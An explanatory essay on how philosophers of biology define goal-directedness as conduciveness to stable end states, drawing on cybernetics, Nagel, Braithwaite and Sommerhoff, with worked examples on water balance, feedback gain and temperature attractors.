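# Goals as Stable End States: How Philosophers of Biology Define Goal-Directedness

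## What is a goal if no mind has it in view?

Philosophers of biology call processes in living things goal-directed when they repeatedly reach the same outcome under different circumstances. A standard example is the human body keeping its core temperature near 37 °C. In the cold it shivers and narrows the blood vessels of the skin, and in the heat it sweats and widens them. Another example is the salmon, which hatches in a stream, spends years at sea and then swims back to the same stream. Nobody chooses 37 °C, and the salmon may have no mental picture of its stream, but people still find it natural to say that the shivering and the swimming each have a goal.

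One definition takes this way of speaking literally but does not require a mind. Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, describes goal-directed processes as "conducive to stable end states and their maintenance", and says that the end state is the goal. Naidoo is a legal scholar who wanted a notion of agency that could also cover AI systems, and who took most of the surrounding account from the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh. An end state is the condition in which a process finishes, as the salmon's journey finishes in the stream, or one that it keeps up, as the body maintains its temperature. A process is conducive to that state if it tends to bring it about in a range of circumstances, not only the actual ones. The two usual signs of this are plasticity, the capacity to reach the state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, the capacity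 to compensate for disturbances along the way.

On this definition, a goal is a state of the body or of the fish, not a thought about that state. A state is also a goal only in relation to some process. A stone warming in the sun passes through 37 °C, but that temperature is not the stone's goal, because nothing in the warming tends to stop it there or bring it back. The end state doesn't have to be good, either. Naidoo argues that means can be appropriate or inappropriate to a goal whether or not the goal has any value. This is a reply to philosophers who have argued that a system is supposed to reach a state only if the state is worth reaching. Their view would be a problem for the definition, because physics and chemistry contain no facts about worth.

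Researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" in a much narrower sense than most of the philosophers discussed below. As Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, they usually count an animal's behaviour as goal-directed only if it results from a mental representation of the goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for this. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward worthless to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. An insect flying towards a light is a standard example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed in this sense, though most of those philosophers would say that it is goal-directed.

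### Teleology and backward causation

A teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), explains a process by its goal. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) gives the example "Bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) contrasts Plato, for whom a divine craftsman directs things towards a good outside them, with Aristotle, for whom the goal of a developing organism belongs to the organism itself. The definition of goals as stable end states is closer to Aristotle's view, at least in that it needs no craftsman.

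The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed the reasons biologists distrust explanations that appeal to goals. Such explanations seem to call for a special life-force, put minds where there are none, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and require causes that work backwards in time. A definition of goals as end states must first answer the objection about backward causation. When a salmon leaves the sea, it has not yet arrived in the stream. If its arrival explains its departure, then a future event seems to cause a present one. Duke University's research page *Teleology* illustrates the puzzle with an acorn that seems to be guided by the oak it will become.

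If a goal is a thought in a mind, it can cause behaviour without any future event causing an earlier one. A traveller's thought of home, for example, exists before the journey begins and can cause it in the ordinary way. Defenders of a definition that leaves minds out can't use this obvious explanation, so they need another.

Tugby offers one. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it spends its whole existence in a drawer. In that case no act of cutting ever takes place, so there is no future event that could be doing any causing, and the knife is for cutting all the same. What we say about the knife must therefore be, at least in part, about what it can do here and now. Tugby is talking about functions, but the point carries over to goals. A salmon that a bear catches at the river mouth was on its way to its stream, and what made this true was the way the fish was steering at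 the time. To say that a process is directed at an end state is to describe how it is already disposed to behave, and everything that causes the behaviour lies in the present or the past. This seems to me*—*

or so a defender of the definition might put it—a full answer to the charge of backward causation. Tugby grants that ends which never come about raise difficult questions of their own, but they are different questions.

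If a goal is not a cause, it is unclear what we learn by citing it. Walsh's *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) starts by requiring any account of teleological explanation to be consistent with the completeness of mechanism. Explanation by goals then has to answer a question that mechanical explanation leaves open. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah turns left because the gazelle jumped left, and it would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. Nerves and muscles produce each turn, while the goal of catching the gazelle explains why the cheetah turned left rather than right, given where the gazelle was. Fulda agrees with Walsh on this point and objects only that Walsh does not specify which physical arrangements give a system goals.

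In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he hoped to rid biology of Aristotle's final causes while keeping a respectable term for adapted, goal-directed systems. Biologists could then deny that evolution follows a plan and still say that its products behave purposively. The word's meaning has since shifted. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) report a now commonplace distinction in which teleology means actually having a goal and teleonomy means acting as if one had a goal. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* avoids "teleonomy" because, if physiologists can test for goals by experiment, there is no need to call them merely apparent. In the later usage, the definition of a goal as a stable end state is teleological, because it implies that the salmon really has a goal.

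### Goals and functions

We can ask what a stag's antlers are for but, as Okasha remarks, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Antlers are structures, which don't unfold over time and finish somewhere, so they can't have an end state. Any part or trait might have a function, which is what it is for, but only processes, activities and behaviours, and the organisms that engage in them, can have goals. Mayr connected functions and goals by calling organs the executors of goal-directed processes. The heart, for example, carries out the circulation of the blood.

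When something can have both a function and a goal, the two are often the same. Saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates is practically the same as saying that its goal is to attract mates. In 1973, though, the philosopher Larry Wright described a case in which the two seem to differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of the day. According to Wright, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. He says its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

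Okasha accepts that light is the main cue the plankton follow, but thinks the benefit is more likely something else that goes with light intensity, such as avoiding predators. With this correction to Wright's example, the goal and the function still differ. Okasha is less convinced by Wright's further suggestion that a function may be a later *consequence* of the goal. If a behaviour brings about its goal, and the goal in turn brings about some benefit, then reaching the goal also raises the animal's fitness, and could be called the function just as reasonably as the benefit could.

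An experimenter can use the lamps to change the conditions and find the goal by watching where the plankton settle, without knowing their ancestry. On the standard theory of function, however, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and watching the plankton today could not establish that alone.

Tugby connects functions and goals more tightly, and treats goals as more basic. On the theory he defends, something has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat, for example, has the function of gauging temperature because the thermostat as a whole is goal-directed. If he is right, a theory of functions that leaves out goals is incomplete.

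### Nagel's three families of view

In 1977 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel sorted accounts of goal-directedness into three families. On the intentional view, the model for all goal-directedness is an agent who has a goal in mind and acts to achieve it. On Mayr's program view, a process is goal-directed because an evolved program guides it and encodes its goal. On the system-property view, which Nagel defended, goal-directedness consists in how a system is organised and behaves. This view came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In an influential 1943 paper, Norbert Wiener and colleagues equated purposive behaviour with "purpose controlled by feed-back", meaning that the system corrects itself according to how far it is from its goal.

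Nagel rejected the intentional view as a general account because it leaves out too much. Biologists of his day regarded a tadpole's development into a frog as a clear case of a goal-directed process, but no part of the tadpole wants to be a frog. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to meet this difficulty a year earlier by arguing that wanting is only the core of the concept, and that we extend it to any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently *like* wanting. Nagel replied that the tadpole's inner state would presumably be some complex of its genetic material, which doesn't resemble a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha finds the reply strong, but he allows that Woodfield may have been right that biologists who speak of goals are partly thinking of themselves.

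Single cells are also a problem for the intentional view. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) argues that anyone who takes agency to presuppose cognition must either treat bacteria as mere automata or credit them with full-blown cognition. His later example of an amoeba suggests why neither option is attractive. An amoeba hunts paramecia by following chemical traces and engulfing what it catches. It has none of a cheetah's equipment, but the goal of catching prey explains the pattern of pursuit in both.

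The definition of a goal as a stable end state belongs with the system-property view. Naidoo treats goal-directed behaviour as an observable consequence of the architecture of adaptive systems, and the definition includes neither an inner representation of the end state nor a program that encodes it. It therefore applies in the same way to the tadpole, the salmon and the regulation of body temperature.

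### Decline and return

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers gave goals and functions equal attention and often discussed them together. After the 1970s, the study of functions became what Tugby calls a philosophical cottage industry, while goal-directedness was largely neglected. Okasha suggests several reasons. Cybernetics had lost its prominence, and the best-known attempts to define goal-directedness had run into conceptual difficulties. Biologists also talk often about functions but rarely about goals, so philosophers who saw their job as analysing the terms scientists use chose functions.

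Interest has since returned, largely through the claim that organisms are agents, which Fulda describes as a central topic in the philosophy of biology. The people who revived the subject do not all mean the same thing by a goal. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* examines a school that identifies an organism's goal with its own conditions of existence, which is much narrower than any stable end state. *Mind Everywhere* explicitly makes a partial return to the mentalistic approach, but for the lowest forms of intelligence it requires only persistence and plasticity in promoting a goal, which are also the system-property view's criteria.

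In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call the new perspective theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They object to the claim that neither physiology, nor development, nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. One can define a goal as a stable end state without accepting that claim, since the definition is compatible with a complete physical explanation of the salmon's swimming.

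## What makes a process conducive to an end state?

Suppose that Ann takes in 2.5 litres of water on Monday from food and drink. She loses 0.9 litres through her breath, skin and bowels and 1.6 litres as urine, so the amount of water in her body is the same at the end of the day as at the start. (These figures are illustrative but realistic for an adult in a mild climate.) Beth's Monday is exactly the same, but her kidneys produce 1.6 litres of urine every day, whatever else happens. Tuesday is hot, and both women again take in 2.5 litres but lose 1.9 litres through breath, skin and bowels. Ann's kidneys cut their output to 0.6 litres, which keeps her in balance. Beth's still produce 1.6 litres, so she loses a litre more than she takes in.

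Both women ended Monday in the same state, but only Ann's kidneys were conducive to it. The women differ in what would have happened if they had lost more water, and Monday's events don't reveal that difference. Observing them for longer wouldn't reveal it either if every day were like Monday, because Beth could stay in balance for years. An end state can therefore follow a process every time without the process being conducive to it.

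Persistence also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines a disturbance as whatever *would* prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Tuesday's heat did not put Ann out of balance, so it counts as a disturbance only because it would have done so if her kidneys had worked as they did on Monday.

### Correcting by the margin of error

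An early attempt to describe such processes in general terms came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that narrow the gap between the current state and a goal.

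Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define a goal as the final condition of a behaviour, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final condition, even though someone made it for a purpose. A gun has no goal of its own either, since someone can just as well fire it at random.

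Engineers sometimes use "feedback" for any arrangement that returns part of a machine's output to it as input, as in some amplifiers. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the term only for negative feedback, which corrects an object's behavior to reduce its "margin of error", or distance from its goal.

Their paper contains no formulas, but a short calculation shows how such a loop works and how it can go wrong. Suppose that a steering device is pointing 8 degrees to one side of its target, and that at each step it turns back by *k* times its current error. Each step then multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks towards zero (8, 4, 2, 1). If *k* is 1.5, the device overshoots every time, but by less and less (8, −4, 2, −1). If *k* is 2.5, it overshoots by more and more (8, −12, 18, −27). In this last case, the device still measures its error and turns against it, but each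 turn leaves it further from the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light, and they compare it to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When a patient with such damage tries to drink from a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer to the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

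Their definition of a goal fits torpedoes better than body temperature. It requires a relation to another object, and being at 37 °C is not obviously such a relation. It also does not require the system to stay in the final condition after reaching it.

### Several means to one end

In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged reprint of a chapter he published in 1945, the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell lists the marks of goal-directed activity in living things. The activity stops when it reaches the goal, and usually continues if the goal isn't reached. If one method fails, the organism may try others or make more use of one it was already using. The organism can also reach the same goal from different starting points, so the end state is more constant than the way of reaching it.

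One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached to a surface inside a tube. When the biologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of fine particles at it, the animal first bent away. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw water towards it), which pushed the particles away. If they still kept coming, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, and repeated this for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally, it broke loose, swam away and made a new tube elsewhere. The order was not fixed, as *Stentor* sometimes reversed its cilia before it had tried bending away.

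As a wound heals, the tissue under it contracts while skin cells multiply and spread across its surface. In 1936, the surgeon Alexis Carrel claimed that if either process is prevented, the other speeds up enough for the wound to close on the same schedule. The timing may not have matched so exactly, but Russell's point requires only that each process partly makes up for a failure of the other.

A better test is an experiment on rabbits that he takes from a pathologist named Boycott. If an animal loses a lot of blood, its bone marrow makes new red cells until their number is back to normal. If it receives extra blood, its body destroys the surplus. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the blood by transfusion, the rabbit neither makes new cells nor destroys any. If bleeding and transfusion were themselves the triggers, it would have done both. The response must therefore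 depend on whether the number of cells has departed from normal. Similarly, a beetle struggling on its back stops if someone gives it an object to cling to.

Organisms do run out of alternatives. A dung beetle without its hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses the middle legs too, it uses the stumps and the end of its abdomen. But without its front legs it cannot push the ball, because no other part of its body can supply their powerful thrust.

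Russell drew a stronger conclusion, that goal-directed activity is "limited by conditions, but is not determined by them". He found it hard to believe that beginnings could completely determine an activity that reaches the same end from so many of them. But each beginning may fully determine its own route to that end. On Monday Ann's losses of 0.9 litres led to 1.6 litres of urine, and on Tuesday her losses of 1.9 litres led to 0.6, and each day's losses may have fully determined how she reached the same balance. So one can accept what Russell observed about alternative means and still hold that ordinary causes determine the activity. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already contrasted teleology with non-teleology, meaning behaviour that negative feedback does not control, rather than with determinism.

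### Matching the response to the circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), tried to capture what these cases have in common with a relation that he called directive correlation. It holds between a response and the circumstances in which it occurs. Let *C* be some condition at an initial time. Let *E* be the state of the environment a little later, let *R* be the organism's response at that same later time, and let *G* be an end state that comes after both. Then *R* is directively correlated with *E*, with respect to *G*, if *C* could have varied over some range so that:

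- each value of *C* would have produced its own value of *E* and its own value of *R*; and
- every such pair of *E* and *R* would have led to *G*, while mismatched pairs would not.

Sommerhoff called *C* the coenetic variable, from the Greek word for "common", because both the circumstances and the response depend on it. In Ann's case, *C* is the heat of the day, *E* is the amount of water she loses through breath, skin and bowels, *R* is her urine output, and *G* is a body that has neither gained nor lost water. Monday's weather produces the (*E*, *R*) pair (0.9, 1.6) and Tuesday's produces (1.9, 0.6). Both pairs add up to her intake of 2.5 litres, so both lead to *G*. Tuesday's losses with Monday's urine would leave her a litre short, and Monday's losses with Tuesday's urine would leave her with a litre too much.

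Passing 1.6 litres of urine is right on one day and wrong on the next, so a process is conducive to the end state because of how its response varies with the circumstances. Beth's kidneys do not work this way even on Monday, when she is in balance, because their output would have been the same in any weather.

This definition also applies to responses that do not involve measuring an error. It requires only that something affecting the circumstances also affects the response, in a way that makes the two fit.

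### The range of favourable conditions

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite started from plasticity. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953) he considered an organism in some initial state *e*, together with the conditions *f* around it that affect what it does. The two together determine a chain of events. Braithwaite then collected all the conditions under which this chain would reach a given end state, and called them the variancy. If we write *V* for the variancy and *G* for the end state, then

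*V* = the set of all conditions *f* such that *e* and *f* together lead to *G*.

The behaviour is plastic if *V* has more than one member. Tugby notes that Braithwaite had in mind different environmental conditions as well as different positions in one environment. A rat's food-seeking is plastic if the rat can find food from every entrance of a maze, or in both wet and dry weather.

The "more than one member" condition is too easy to satisfy. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, discusses an objection by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Suppose a defective rat reaches the food from only one starting state and wanders aimlessly in all other cases. If we describe the starting states so finely that moving a single molecule makes a new one, the rat reaches the food from a great many of them. Kodaj replies that we should describe the end state and the activity leading up to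 it at the same level of detail, since they belong to the same level of reality.

This blocks the trick, but I think the trouble is really with the counting.

Beth stays very nearly in balance at every loss between 0.89 and 0.91 litres, a range that contains infinitely many values. Ann's range is wider, since her losses can double without affecting the result. Kodaj's own definition of plasticity handles this better than a count does, because it compares the size of a disturbance with the size of its effect. It requires that moderate changes in the initial state make virtually no difference to the final state.

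We can learn which conditions belong to *V* without trying them all, either by looking at what similar systems have done in the past or by finding out how the system works and calculating. For example, if we know how concentrated human urine can get, we can predict at what point Ann's kidneys will fail her without dehydrating her. This matters for any account that relies on what would happen, because its claims about untried circumstances then rest on ordinary knowledge of mechanisms.

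Nagel's notion of persistence concerns disturbances that occur after the process has begun. If someone blocks a passage that the rat was about to take, it looks for another, and if someone puts hurdles in its way, it climbs over them. The distinction is useful, though not sharp, because one could treat the blocked passage as another condition in *V*, or the moment after the blocking as a new starting point. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel used it against Mayr's view that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it. On Nagel's account, a program controls the knee-jerk reflex too, but the reflex has no persistence. The leg kicks when something taps the tendon, and if something blocks the kick, the leg does not complete it in another way.

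### A state that the parts vary to keep

Nagel gave his most detailed definition of goal-directedness in *The Structure of Science* (1961). It concerns the parts of a system and how they vary together. According to Suppes, Nagel considered the systems approach of Sommerhoff and of Wiener and his colleagues the most reasonable one, and set it out with particular care.

Tugby reconstructs Nagel's account as follows. Let *S* be a system in an environment *E*, and let *G* be a state that *S* has or could have. *S* has parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, whose states can change. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the states of these parts at a given time, then *AxByCz* describes the state of *S* as a whole at that time. Suppose *S* is in *G*, and one part then changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel called this a primary variation. *S* is directively organised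 towards *G* if, whenever a primary variation within some range occurs, the other parts change in such a way that *S* is still in *G* at a later time, or is at least on its way back to it. A further variable for the state of *E* covers changes outside the system.

Let *x* be the water Ann loses through breath, skin and bowels, *y* her urine and *z* her intake, all in litres a day. She is in *G*, water balance, when *x* + *y* = *z*. The figures in the table are again illustrative.

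| Day | Intake (*z*) | Other losses (*x*) | Urine needed for balance (*y*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Balance |
| Hot | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | Balance |
| Very hot | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | Deficit, because the kidneys cannot go so low |
| Very hot, with extra drinking | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | Balance |

The rise in losses from 0.9 to 1.9 litres is a primary variation. It would leave Ann a litre short if her urine and intake stayed the same, but her kidneys compensate by producing less urine, up to a limit. An adult on an ordinary diet has to get rid of roughly 600 milliosmoles of dissolved waste a day (a milliosmole measures the number of dissolved particles), and human kidneys can fit at most about 1,200 into a litre of urine. They therefore have to produce at least about 0.5 litres of urine a day (600 ÷ 1,200).

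With an intake of 2.5 litres, the kidneys can compensate for other losses of up to 2.0 litres. If those losses reach 2.2 litres, Ann has to produce only 0.3 litres of urine to stay in balance. But her kidneys need to produce about 0.5, so she loses 2.7 litres in total, 0.2 more than she takes in. That is a small shortfall for a body that holds more than 30 litres of water, but after five such days she is a litre down. If water is available and thirst leads her to drink at least another 0.2 litres a day, she is back in balance.

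In this sense, one system can be more conducive to an end state than another. Nagel compared systems by the range of primary variations they can compensate for. Beth's kidneys can cope with losses of 0.9 litres and no others. Ann's can cope with losses of up to 2.0 litres as long as she takes in 2.5, and with thirst and a supply of water she can cope with much more. Tugby observes that any particular minimum range for calling a process conducive would seem arbitrary, and that Braithwaite and Nagel both treated plasticity and persistence as matters of degree. Without a minimum, even a marble in a bowl may have to count as slightly goal-directed. Nagel didn't want this result, so he added a requirement that the variables be independent of one another.

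The comparison works well when one range includes all of another, as Ann's includes Beth's, but often neither range includes the other. If one animal copes well with drought and badly with too much water, and another does the reverse, we cannot tell which is more conducive to water balance by asking whose range is more inclusive. We would have to decide how much each kind of disturbance matters, perhaps by how common it is where the animals live.

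### Kidneys, muscles and thirst

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes Nagel's own, different version of the water example, in which a system keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. The system's two main parts are the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. When the proportion of water rises or falls, both rates change, and their combined effect brings it back to about 90 per cent. Bedau says he simplified this from Nagel, who had simplified it from the physiologist Walter Cannon.

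The figure of 90 per cent is about right for plasma, the liquid part of the blood, but whole blood is closer to 80 per cent water. The body regulates the concentration of dissolved particles in the plasma more closely than it regulates the percentage of water. Cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, respond to a rise in this concentration of only one or two per cent by triggering the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys keep more water and produce less urine. A rise in concentration also makes us thirsty.

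The kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid from the blood each day and return nearly all of it. This slows water loss, but it can't replace water the body has already lost. Replacement water comes from drinking and eating, apart from a little that the body makes when it breaks down food.

The weak point in Nagel's account is the role it gives to the muscles. They hold a large share of the body's water, and some of it passes into the blood by osmosis when the blood becomes more concentrated. Osmosis, the passive movement of water towards the side with more dissolved particles, spreads a shortage around the body without reducing it. As far as anyone knows, the muscles have no mechanism for monitoring the blood and topping it up. Nagel needed to include thirst. Carrel's account of severe bleeding, which Russell had quoted, included both thirst and the movement of fluid out of the muscles.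 The patient feels an intense thirst, and the blood absorbs what he drinks.

Nagel's definition still applies if we replace the muscles with thirst. The system has parts that vary so as to keep it in *G*, though one of them now works through the whole animal's behavior.

### Why feedback is not the definition

Ann's thirst and her kidneys both work largely by negative feedback, and so do many of the standard examples of goal-directedness. This makes sense because a system that responds to its own error doesn't need to detect what caused it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* lists open windows, draughts and changes in the weather as disturbances for a thermostat, which can respond to all of them in the same way because they all change the room's temperature. Feedback can therefore make a process conducive to an end state in a wide range of circumstances without a separate mechanism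 for each, including circumstances that no designer has encountered and that never arose during the system's evolution.

A process can also be conducive to an end state without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that, according to Rosenblueth and colleagues, nerve impulses from its eyes would probably arrive too late to alter the movement. They still count the strike as purposeful. The snake aims at the frog wherever it happens to be, which gives the behaviour some plasticity, but if the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake misses, so the behaviour has hardly any persistence. Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which is hard to reconcile with their class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Perhaps they meant only that the snake must receive some signal from the frog before it strikes.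 It must, but it uses that signal to aim, not to correct the movement in progress.

Thirst is partly anticipatory. It begins to fade within minutes of drinking, before most of the water has reached the blood, because the brain uses signals from the mouth, throat and gut to predict the water's effect. If we stayed thirsty until the blood was back to normal, we would drink too much. Similarly, a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. If it always ran towards the mouse's present position, it might catch slow mice but would lose many of the fast ones.

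A process can also have feedback without being conducive to an end state. The steering device with *k* at 2.5 and the patient whose hand swings wildly as the glass approaches both have feedback loops, but neither loop tends to bring about the end state. To find out whether a process with feedback is conducive, we have to know how strong the correction is and how quickly it arrives, and then work out where the process would go from various starting points.

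Bedau notes that some defenders of the system-property view prefer to define goal-directedness by internal features such as feedback loops, but he regards behavioural definitions as more common. Nagel's 1961 definition is behavioural. It requires the parts of a system to compensate for one another's changes but does not specify how, so one can often establish that a system is plastic and persistent before knowing much about how it works inside. Nagel could therefore be wrong about the muscles and still be right that the body is organised to keep its water in balance.

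## When is an end state stable, and must it be a fixed state?

A pencil balanced on its point and a pencil lying on a desk would both stay where they are if nothing disturbed them, but only the second is in a stable state. A slight push topples the first, while the second rocks a little and lies still again. Whether a state is stable therefore depends on what the system does when it is near that state but not in it.

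The mathematics of dynamical systems represents a system as a point that moves through the space of all its possible states. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which the system moves from all nearby states. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. The bigger the basin, the further the system can be pushed from the attractor and still return.

In *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2014) defines an attractor more strictly, as a region that a system can enter but cannot leave. He adds that complex systems rarely have such attractors, because an outside event can always push the system out of the region. Instead, they have approximate attractors, which they are unlikely to leave. He measures how attractive a region is by the probability that the system enters it minus the probability that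 it leaves. Most stable states in biology are approximate attractors. For example, a fever or a cold night rarely moves a healthy body far from 37 °C for long, but an hour in icy water can.

### A body returning to 37 °C

A single equation shows how such a state can attract a system. Let *x* be the temperature of a body in °C, and let *x*∗ be its set point, the temperature at which it makes no correction. Then

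dx/dt = −k(x − x∗) + d

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the temperature changes, *k* is the strength of the correction and *d* is any steady heating, from hot surroundings or from exercise. Suppose that *x*∗ is 37 °C and *k* is 0.5 per hour. A body that is one degree too warm then cools at half a degree per hour, and it cools more and more slowly as it gets closer to 37. (A healthy body corrects itself faster than this, but the numbers are easy to work with.)

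If there is no heat load (*d* = 0), the gap between the body's temperature and 37 °C shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5t) in *t* hours. A body that starts at 39 °C cools to about 37.7 °C after two hours and about 37.3 °C after four, and one that starts at 35 °C warms to about 36.3 °C after two. Both approach 37 °C, so it is an attractor. In the equation its basin contains every temperature, but a real body's basin is limited. Shivering usually stops when the core temperature falls to around 30 °C, and someone that cold may not warm up again without help.

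Under a constant heat load of 1 °C per hour, the body's temperature stops changing when −0.5(x − 37) + 1 = 0, which happens at 39 °C. At that temperature, the body loses heat as fast as the load supplies it. This state is also stable, since a body at 40 cools to 39 and a body at 37 warms up to it. The correction depends on the error, so at 37 it would vanish and the load would warm the body again. In general, the temperature settles at x∗ + d/k. Doubling *k* would halve the offset to one degree, but no finite *k* would remove it.

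Negative feedback will eventually suppress a deviation caused by a passing disturbance, but a correction proportional to the present error can't suppress a deviation that a constant load keeps renewing. Heylighen's paper on ageing overlooks this limit when it claims that negative feedback will eventually suppress any deviation. Similarly, during steady exercise, a person's core temperature rises for a while and then levels off above its resting value.

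A system can remove the offset if its correction also depends on past error. Let *z* be a running total of the error, which grows by one for every hour the body spends one degree above 37 and shrinks when the body is below it. We then need two equations:

dx/dt = −k(x − x∗) − mz + d

dz/dt = x − x∗

The total *z* stops changing only when *x* is exactly 37. While the body is too warm, *z* grows, and so does the cooling that depends on it. When the temperature settles back at 37, the correction for present error is zero, and the cooling from the accumulated total cancels the whole load. Engineers call this integral control. The table compares the two arrangements for a body that starts at 37 °C, with *d* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.04.

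| Hours under the heat load | Correcting present error only (°C) | Correcting present and accumulated error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| 12 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 24 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| 48 | 39.0 | 37.0 |

The accumulated correction is slow at first because the total has to build up. Increasing *m* would speed it up, but if *m* is above 0.0625, the body overshoots and gets too cold before it settles. An organism would also need a physical way to store the running total, such as the concentration of a substance it makes faster when too warm.

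### Goals as attractors

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes that a goal is an attractor, provided that the system is far from equilibrium. "Equilibrium" has two meanings here. In the equation, 37 °C is a mathematical equilibrium because nothing changes once the body is there. It is not a physical equilibrium, because a warm body in a cool room loses heat and has to burn food to replace it. If it stopped burning food, it would cool to room temperature. Fur slows the loss, but Heylighen observes in an earlier paper that fur alone can't keep a mammal warmer than its surroundings, and that death is a living organism's only true equilibrium.

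Principia Cybernetica Web distinguishes a merely stable system, which returns to its equilibrium without effort, from a goal-directed system, which has to work to keep a state that would not otherwise last. Not everyone agrees that goals require such work, but the rest of Heylighen's proposal depends only on the attractor and its basin, so it can be assessed separately.

He uses the proposal to explain the features by which earlier writers had tried to define goal-directedness. One is equifinality, where different starting points lead to the same end state. This follows from the definition of a basin of attraction, which is a set of starting points that lead to the same attractor. Each starting point also has its own path to the attractor, which gives the process plasticity. If something pushes the system off its path but not out of the basin, the system will still go to the attractor, which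 gives it persistence.

Heylighen also mentions concerted action, in which several parts of a system contribute to one result. In water balance, a state of the system includes both kidney activity and how much the person is drinking. A path to balance runs through these combined states, so it specifies how the two change together, and no part needs to have the goal on its own.

This derivation is elegant, but it establishes only a limited kind of persistence. A disturbance can move the system within its space of states, as when someone with a temperature of 37 °C spends a few minutes in a sauna. It can also change the conditions under which the system operates, as the constant heat load does. That load moves the attractor from 37 to 39 °C, and the body goes to the new attractor as reliably as it went to the old one, without ever leaving a basin. So staying within a basin doesn't guarantee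 that a system compensates for a lasting change in its conditions. A body with integral control does compensate, because its attractor is at 37 °C whatever the load is, and only the running total settles at a different value. Heylighen could reply that persistence requires an attractor that stays in place over a range of conditions, but that is an additional requirement, which having a basin doesn't ensure.

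Convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, show why the additional requirement matters. They are far from equilibrium, and Center Leo Apostel's *A Research Story*, an account of the work of Heylighen's research group, points out that a small reduction in the temperature difference may destroy one. The group does not regard such fragile systems as effectively goal-directed, even though they maintain themselves as long as conditions are ideal. By contrast, Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* treats every self-maintaining network of reactions as directed at its own maintenance from the moment it exists, and resilience makes that goal-directedness last. On either account, a convection cell pursues its goal very poorly, if at all.

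The group has also tried to explain how attractors of the right sort could arise without a designer. It simulates reaction networks and looks for what it calls organizations, which are sets of substances whose reactions produce nothing outside the set and replace everything they consume. According to Center Leo Apostel, organizations appear spontaneously when the networks are large and complex enough, and in the long run the network's attractors correspond to them. The group does not yet know how large a network has to be, or what gives some organizations much bigger basins than others.

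### Staying in the goal

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield states part of the idea as a formal condition. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield 2012) describes a model in which time passes in steps and each individual has a goal that may depend on its own history and that of its environment. Once an individual is in its goal state, it stays there forever, and its goal stays the same. Until then, it goes to a randomly chosen state at each step.

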